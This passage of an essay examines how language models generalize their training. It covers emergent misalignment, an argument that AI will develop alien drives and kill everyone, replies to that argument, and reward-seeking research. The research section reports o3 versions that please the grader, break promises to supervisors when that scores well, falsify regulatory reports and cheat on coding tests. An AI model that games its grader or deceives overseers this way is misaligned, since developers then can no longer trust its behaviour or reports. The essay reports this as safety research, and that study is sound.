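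Experts failed to predict emergent misalignment, which is evidence against the view that human intuition is a good guide to how models extend their training. But the experts may have been asked the wrong question, because predicting the result of fine-tuning is different from judging what else a person who wrote insecure code would do. An experimenter could show people the training examples, ask them to rate how likely the writer is to lie, steal or give bad medical advice, and compare the ratings with how often the fine-tuned model does each. A close match on traits that seem unrelated would be good evidence that models use human ideas about character. Repeating the comparison with a model pretrained on different stories would help show where those ideas came from.

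### The argument that training produces alien drives

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expect motives to generalize much less recognizably. This expectation is part of their argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that an AI far more capable than people would kill everyone if developers built it with anything like current methods.

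1. Developers grow an AI by adjusting an enormous number of weights until its outputs score well. They don't write its motives and can't read them off from the weights.
2. Training a system to succeed at difficult tasks produces something that behaves as if it wants things, because persistent pursuit of a goal is useful for many tasks.
3. Many different drives would produce good behaviour during training. Training rewards the behaviour and doesn't check which drive lies behind it.
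4. The drives that result will therefore be related to what the developers wanted only in complicated ways, and will come apart from it when the system has options it lacked in training.
5. A sufficiently powerful system will have many such options, and the futures that best satisfy strange drives are very unlikely to include flourishing human beings.

Their main analogy is evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who reproduced, and a taste for sweet food helped them do so when energy was scarce. Their descendants kept that taste but didn't come to want to reproduce as much as possible, and they invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but provides almost no energy. Someone who knew only what natural selection had rewarded would have had little chance of predicting that.

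Yudkowsky and Soares don't think learning from human text removes the problem, because a system can predict what people say without thinking the way they do.

The third premise applies underdetermination to motives and is hard to dispute, but the fourth doesn't follow from it alone. A thousand green emeralds fit both "green" and "grue", yet people reliably choose "green". The network would end up with alien drives only if its inductive bias toward some drives over others differed greatly from people's. Natural selection could not start with animals that already understood reproduction and make them care about it. Post-training starts with a network pretrained on millions of descriptions of honesty, kindness and obedience, so the analogy with natural selection leaves out pretraining, the stage that matters most for this question.

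Emergent misalignment gives some support to both sides. Training on a narrow task changed a model's apparent motives in a way experts had not foreseen, as Yudkowsky and Soares would expect, but the new motives were those of a familiar villain. The grid puzzles are better evidence that models generalize strangely, because models sometimes fitted the examples with rules that hardly anyone would have considered.

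### Carlsmith's replies

In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (November 2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith answers Yudkowsky and Soares partly by arguing that pretraining makes human-like concepts available. If a network already represents honesty much as people do, post-training can attach the Assistant's behaviour to that concept instead of building a substitute from rewards alone. The evidence Marks and colleagues collect supports this, since the signals for traits such as sycophancy and secrecy respond to both human characters and the Assistant.

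But a model can have a concept without generalizing by it, as RoBERTa's late shift to grammatical rules showed. A model might represent honesty well and still learn to say what the raters will believe. That requires only a good understanding of raters, which pretraining also supplies.

Carlsmith's other reply is that safe behaviour may not require human-like motives. Yudkowsky and Soares ask what would happen if an AI's drives determined the future without limit, and by that standard almost any mismatch looks fatal. But a safe AI only has to refuse to seize power or deceive its developers in the situations it actually encounters. If a translation system always refuses to forge contracts, it is safe in that respect even if its reasons would baffle us.

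This lowers the standard considerably, but the refusals still have to generalize to situations that differ from training, including ones where the system is more capable and could succeed at something it could never have tried before. Yudkowsky and Soares think that a system with strange drives will find a way around any such restraint once it has enough options. Carlsmith's reply requires the restraint to be dependable only over the options developers actually give the system, rather than every option one can imagine. How wide that range will be depends on how quickly developers hand over power as well as on how networks learn.

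### Whether reinforcement learning wears away what pretraining gave

Both sides rely on assumptions about what happens after pretraining. *Reinforcement learning* is the part of post-training that rewards a model when a grader, such as a person or a test program, scores its answers highly. As Marks and colleagues point out, networks with random starting weights have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level this way, with no human games to copy. Enough reinforcement learning can therefore create goal-directed behaviour that does not come from human characters.

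How closely language models extend their training the way people would expect probably depends on what they were like before it. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes training as selecting patterns of thought according to their consequences, though implicit priors over those patterns also affect which ones survive. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* explores how a model's condition before reinforcement learning shapes the result, including through what it calls rich-get-richer dynamics. A model can only earn reward for things it sometimes does, so a habit that pretraining made common has more early chances to be rewarded.

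Reinforcement learning can also spread traits that nobody rewarded. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation, which biologists use to track how a trait changes from one generation to the next. Let s be a score for how much of the trait an answer shows, and let ω be the answer's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. If the score of any given answer stays the same, the change in the average level T of the trait is

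ΔT = Cov(ω, s) = E[ωs] − E[ω] × E[s]

E stands for the average over the model's answers before the step. The trait becomes more common if training happens to favour answers that show it. Suppose a user suggests an answer to each arithmetic question, and training rewards only correct answers:

| Kind of answer | Share before | ω | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the hint, correct | 30% | 1.2 | 36% |
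| Follows the hint, wrong | 10% | 0.8 | 8% |
| Ignores the hint, correct | 20% | 1.2 | 24% |
| Ignores the hint, wrong | 40% | 0.8 | 32% |

Hint-following rises from 40% to 44%, which matches the increase the formula gives (0.44 − 1 × 0.40 = 0.04). No one rewarded hint-following, but it was more common among correct answers than wrong ones.

Soubki and colleagues tested this on a small Qwen model with half a billion weights. They trained it on multiple-choice questions that came with a hint, and rewarded it only for correct answers. They then measured how much wrong hints changed its answers to 512 other questions. Models trained on hints that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint. With four options, a hint that is right half the time is right twice as often as a random guess, so a model that is weak at arithmetic gains a lot by following it.

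The equation closely matched the measured changes, but it can only account for a change after the fact, because calculating ω requires the model as it is after the step. It also doesn't explain why rewarding correct answers in training should make the model more likely to follow wrong hints in the test. That depends on the model's inductive bias, which in this case favoured "trust the user" over "trust the user when the hint matches the arithmetic".

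### Pleasing the grader

A more worrying trait is *reward-seeking*, in which a model works out what its grader wants and does that. Christiano had feared something similar, that models would give whatever answer looks best to their trainers. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because, as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, a reward-seeking model behaves the same as one that follows their intent, and the training examples are consistent with both.

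Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, found a way to separate them. They took copies of a model and fine-tuned each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers one way of writing code and users prefer another. In the other copy's documents, the preferences are reversed. The documents describe only what each party wants and never show an AI acting on it. If the two copies then write code differently, the difference reveals whose wishes the model follows:

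grader gap = rate of a feature when the grader wants it and users don't − rate when users want it and the grader doesn't

They applied this to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that targeted capabilities and included no safety training. On average over 14 coding tests, the gap in favour of the grader grew during the run, whether the grader was compared with users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. The gaps between those other parties changed comparatively little. The trend was clear on some tests and uncertain on others.

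The same method can set honesty against success. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then can't finish its task without it. The accompanying paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, gives these rates of breaking the promise:

| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
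|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In each case the documents described OpenAI's leadership as preferring the opposite, so the late version was honest mostly when it predicted that honesty would score well. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, gave a similar result.

Højmark and colleagues checked their method on models with known aims. They trained versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to please users, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. The method mostly identified whom each version was trained to please, though it had trouble with the one trained to please users. It also measured a larger grader gap, 86 points instead of 33, for a version that Redwood Research had trained in a way that led it to cheat on coding tests. The main evidence about o3 still comes from a single training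 run and mostly short programming tasks, and fine-tuning on false documents may have changed the models in other ways.

One plausible reason for the trend is that a habit suited to one kind of task earns reward only there, while trying to please the grader can earn reward everywhere. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to argue that reward-seeking can become dominant even from a very low prior if training is varied enough. As a simpler illustration, suppose reward-seeking starts a thousand times less likely than an ordinary habit suited to each task, and every rewarded step multiplies the weight of whatever produced the answer by 1.1. After 100 steps on one task, both weights have grown equally, so the odds are still 1,000 to 1 against reward-seeking. If the 100 steps are spread evenly over ten tasks, each habit's weight grows by a factor of 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6, while the weight of reward-seeking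 grows by 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800, which puts the odds at about 5 to 1 in favour of reward-seeking.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, so that researchers can test arguments like this one. If varied training does favour reward-seeking, that is a problem, because variety is also the usual remedy for a model that has learned the wrong rule. More kinds of photograph would teach a network that huskies can stand on grass, but more kinds of graded task may only give a reward-seeker more practice, unless the grading departs from what the developers want and someone notices.

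None of this settles whether reinforcement learning erases human ways of generalizing or selects among them. People also try to please examiners, and a model could have learned to do so from characters in its pretraining data who do this. The late version of o3 also understood the invented memos well enough to act on them, so it had not lost what pretraining taught it about leaders, rules and promises. But Højmark and colleagues started measuring after reinforcement learning had begun. Running the same test on the pretrained model, and then at intervals through a much longer training run, would show whether the preference for the grader was there from the start or grew from almost nothing.
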